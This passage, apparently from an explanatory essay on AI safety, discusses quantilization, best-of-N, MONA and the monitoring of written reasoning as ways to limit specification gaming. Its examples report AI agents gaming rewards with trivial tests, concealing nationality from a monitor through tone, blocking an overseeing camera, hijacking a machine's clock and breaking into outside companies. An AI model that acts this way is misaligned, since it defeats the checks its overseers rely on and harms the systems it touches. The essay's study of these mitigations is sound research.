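*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a fully optimized agent learned to lean and fall over. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human games, from sets of 380 to 3,835 games, depending on the task. They did better than the full optimizer in all three tasks. Compared with an agent that imitated all the human games, one quantilizer did clearly better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the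 other two.

Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better a plan can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, a quantilizer might do harm by less often choosing plans that have large benefits the score leaves out.

Language models already use a similar method called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if the model writes it, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. With N = 10, the limit is the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking when the scores are accurate only for typical answers. It tests a method that penalizes untypical answers, using mathematics and reasoning problems.

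Building a quantilizer for long tasks is harder because it needs a trusted source of long plans. A comment on a newsletter from the research group Forethought calls training one "an open problem".

### Rewarding steps that look useful beforehand

Training usually rewards an early step for whatever it leads to later, including successful cheating. In a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove this connection with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes a supervisor's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens.

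In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and code that passed the tests. Suppose good and trivial tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and the code then earns 0.6 with good tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.6 for good tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 1 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

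Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced trivial tests and poor code, despite high scores during training. Training with MONA led to lower scores, but the code did better on tests the model had not seen. Both methods used the same supervision, and MONA did not depend on anyone noticing the cheating.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always determined the correct answer, while cash flow matched that answer 70% of the time. Over five runs, agents with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. Agents trained with MONA scored roughly as high as possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed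 only the nationality, performance fell sharply only for the agents with ordinary training.

The remaining experiment used a simulated grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the run once one box was in the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference between the two methods and began to explore using a learned model to give approval.

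How the supervisor judges each step is crucial. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy picked up the hint. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible beforehand. This also makes the route easier to predict, because a supervisor who approves only steps they expect to help will know roughly how the agent intends to reach the goal.

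MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the supervisor to judge, but admit that this may be a severe constraint for a very capable system. An agent has a reason to make its steps look better than they are. Even if MONA removes the reward for a long scheme, a model may have learned to scheme elsewhere.

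The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they are limited evidence about agents that work for days. Still, the method addresses a kind of training mistake that has since happened at OpenAI, where training rewarded an agent for taking control of a machine to change its clock. A supervisor judging that step before seeing whether it worked would probably have rejected it.

### Written plans and reasoning

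People can also ask an agent to write a plan before acting, then read the exact steps and change any they dislike. On a long task, they can also read its reasoning as it works. The plan and reasoning could reveal much more about the route than the goal does, as long as the text reflects what drives the agent's behaviour, the agent does what it has written, and somebody reads it in time.

Written reasoning can be very informative. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators learned from the agents' writing that most of the agents wanted information about the scoring program. But the investigators read this writing after the attack, too late to prevent it.

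The loan experiment shows how text can mislead. Summaries of otherwise identical Welsh and English applicants gave the same facts in different tones. The English applicant's summary emphasized how little money she had left over, and neither summary gave nationality as a reason. Someone who read only one would have found nothing wrong with it. The monitor also missed the problem, giving average penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The penalty may not have caused the concealment, because the agents still hid the nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded them for mentioning it. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

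It is uncertain how long people will be able to rely on written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors had already called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to the technology site Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers fear companies will adopt designs whose reasoning steps are completely opaque to people.

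An honest plan may still not predict exactly what an agent will do, because the agent has to deal with problems such as spills and broken pails. But if the plan said how many times the broom could retry each step, Mickey would still know everything it might do. A useful plan would include permitted responses to common problems and have the agent ask about any others.

### What a foreseeable route gives up

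The main objection to all these methods is that people use capable systems partly to find solutions they would not have thought of. AlphaGo's move 37 baffled experts, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no human supervisor would have seen its value beforehand. A quantilizer based on human games would also be very unlikely to play it. By Vinge's principle, people who can predict a system's every move give up whatever advantage it had over them.

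But most of the methods don't go that far. A MONA supervisor only has to recognise that a step is useful, and people can often judge a plan they couldn't have produced. The agent can also explain a step before the supervisor judges it, though this gives it more opportunity to mislead. The agent then loses only the useful steps that still look useless after an explanation, as a drawing of an air conditioner would have looked to someone in the 11th century.

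Many tasks don't need a surprising route. Someone who asks an agent to cancel a meeting wants it cancelled in the usual way. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models that completed similar shares of their office tasks differed by a factor of up to 4.7 in how often they changed things without permission. This suggests that restraint doesn't make an agent much worse at this kind of work, since the careful models finished about as many tasks as the others. The comparison doesn't prove that adding a penalty to a given model would leave its performance intact, and meeting Overman and Bayati's strictest target reduced performance considerably.

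Whether an unfamiliar route is worth the risk depends on how much could be gained or lost. Suppose a familiar route is worth 10 and an unfamiliar one is worth 12 but has some chance of doing damage worth 100. The unfamiliar route is better only if that chance is below 2%, and because the route is unfamiliar, there is no record from which to estimate the chance. In Go, the worst outcome is a lost game and the score captures everything that matters, so there is little reason to restrict a program to familiar moves. There is more reason to restrict an agent with access to a company's servers, because it could do far more damage and its objective may leave out things that matter.

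In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because the possible harm was limited. They recommended more monitoring instead, but allowed for earlier use of MONA where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. Agents have since broken into outside companies, which weakens the argument that the possible harm is limited. A company that adopts such limits when its rivals don't may lose customers to those whose systems score higher, even if some of those scores come from cheating.

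The objection is most convincing for research and invention, where useful steps may look nothing like the goal. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a supervisor without a map might have approved every robot that got closer to the exit and led the search into the same dead ends. For such work, people could let a system search freely in a simulation and examine what it found before anyone built or used it. They would still miss some discoveries, such as Bird and Layzell's radio, which depended on a real circuit board and the computers around it.
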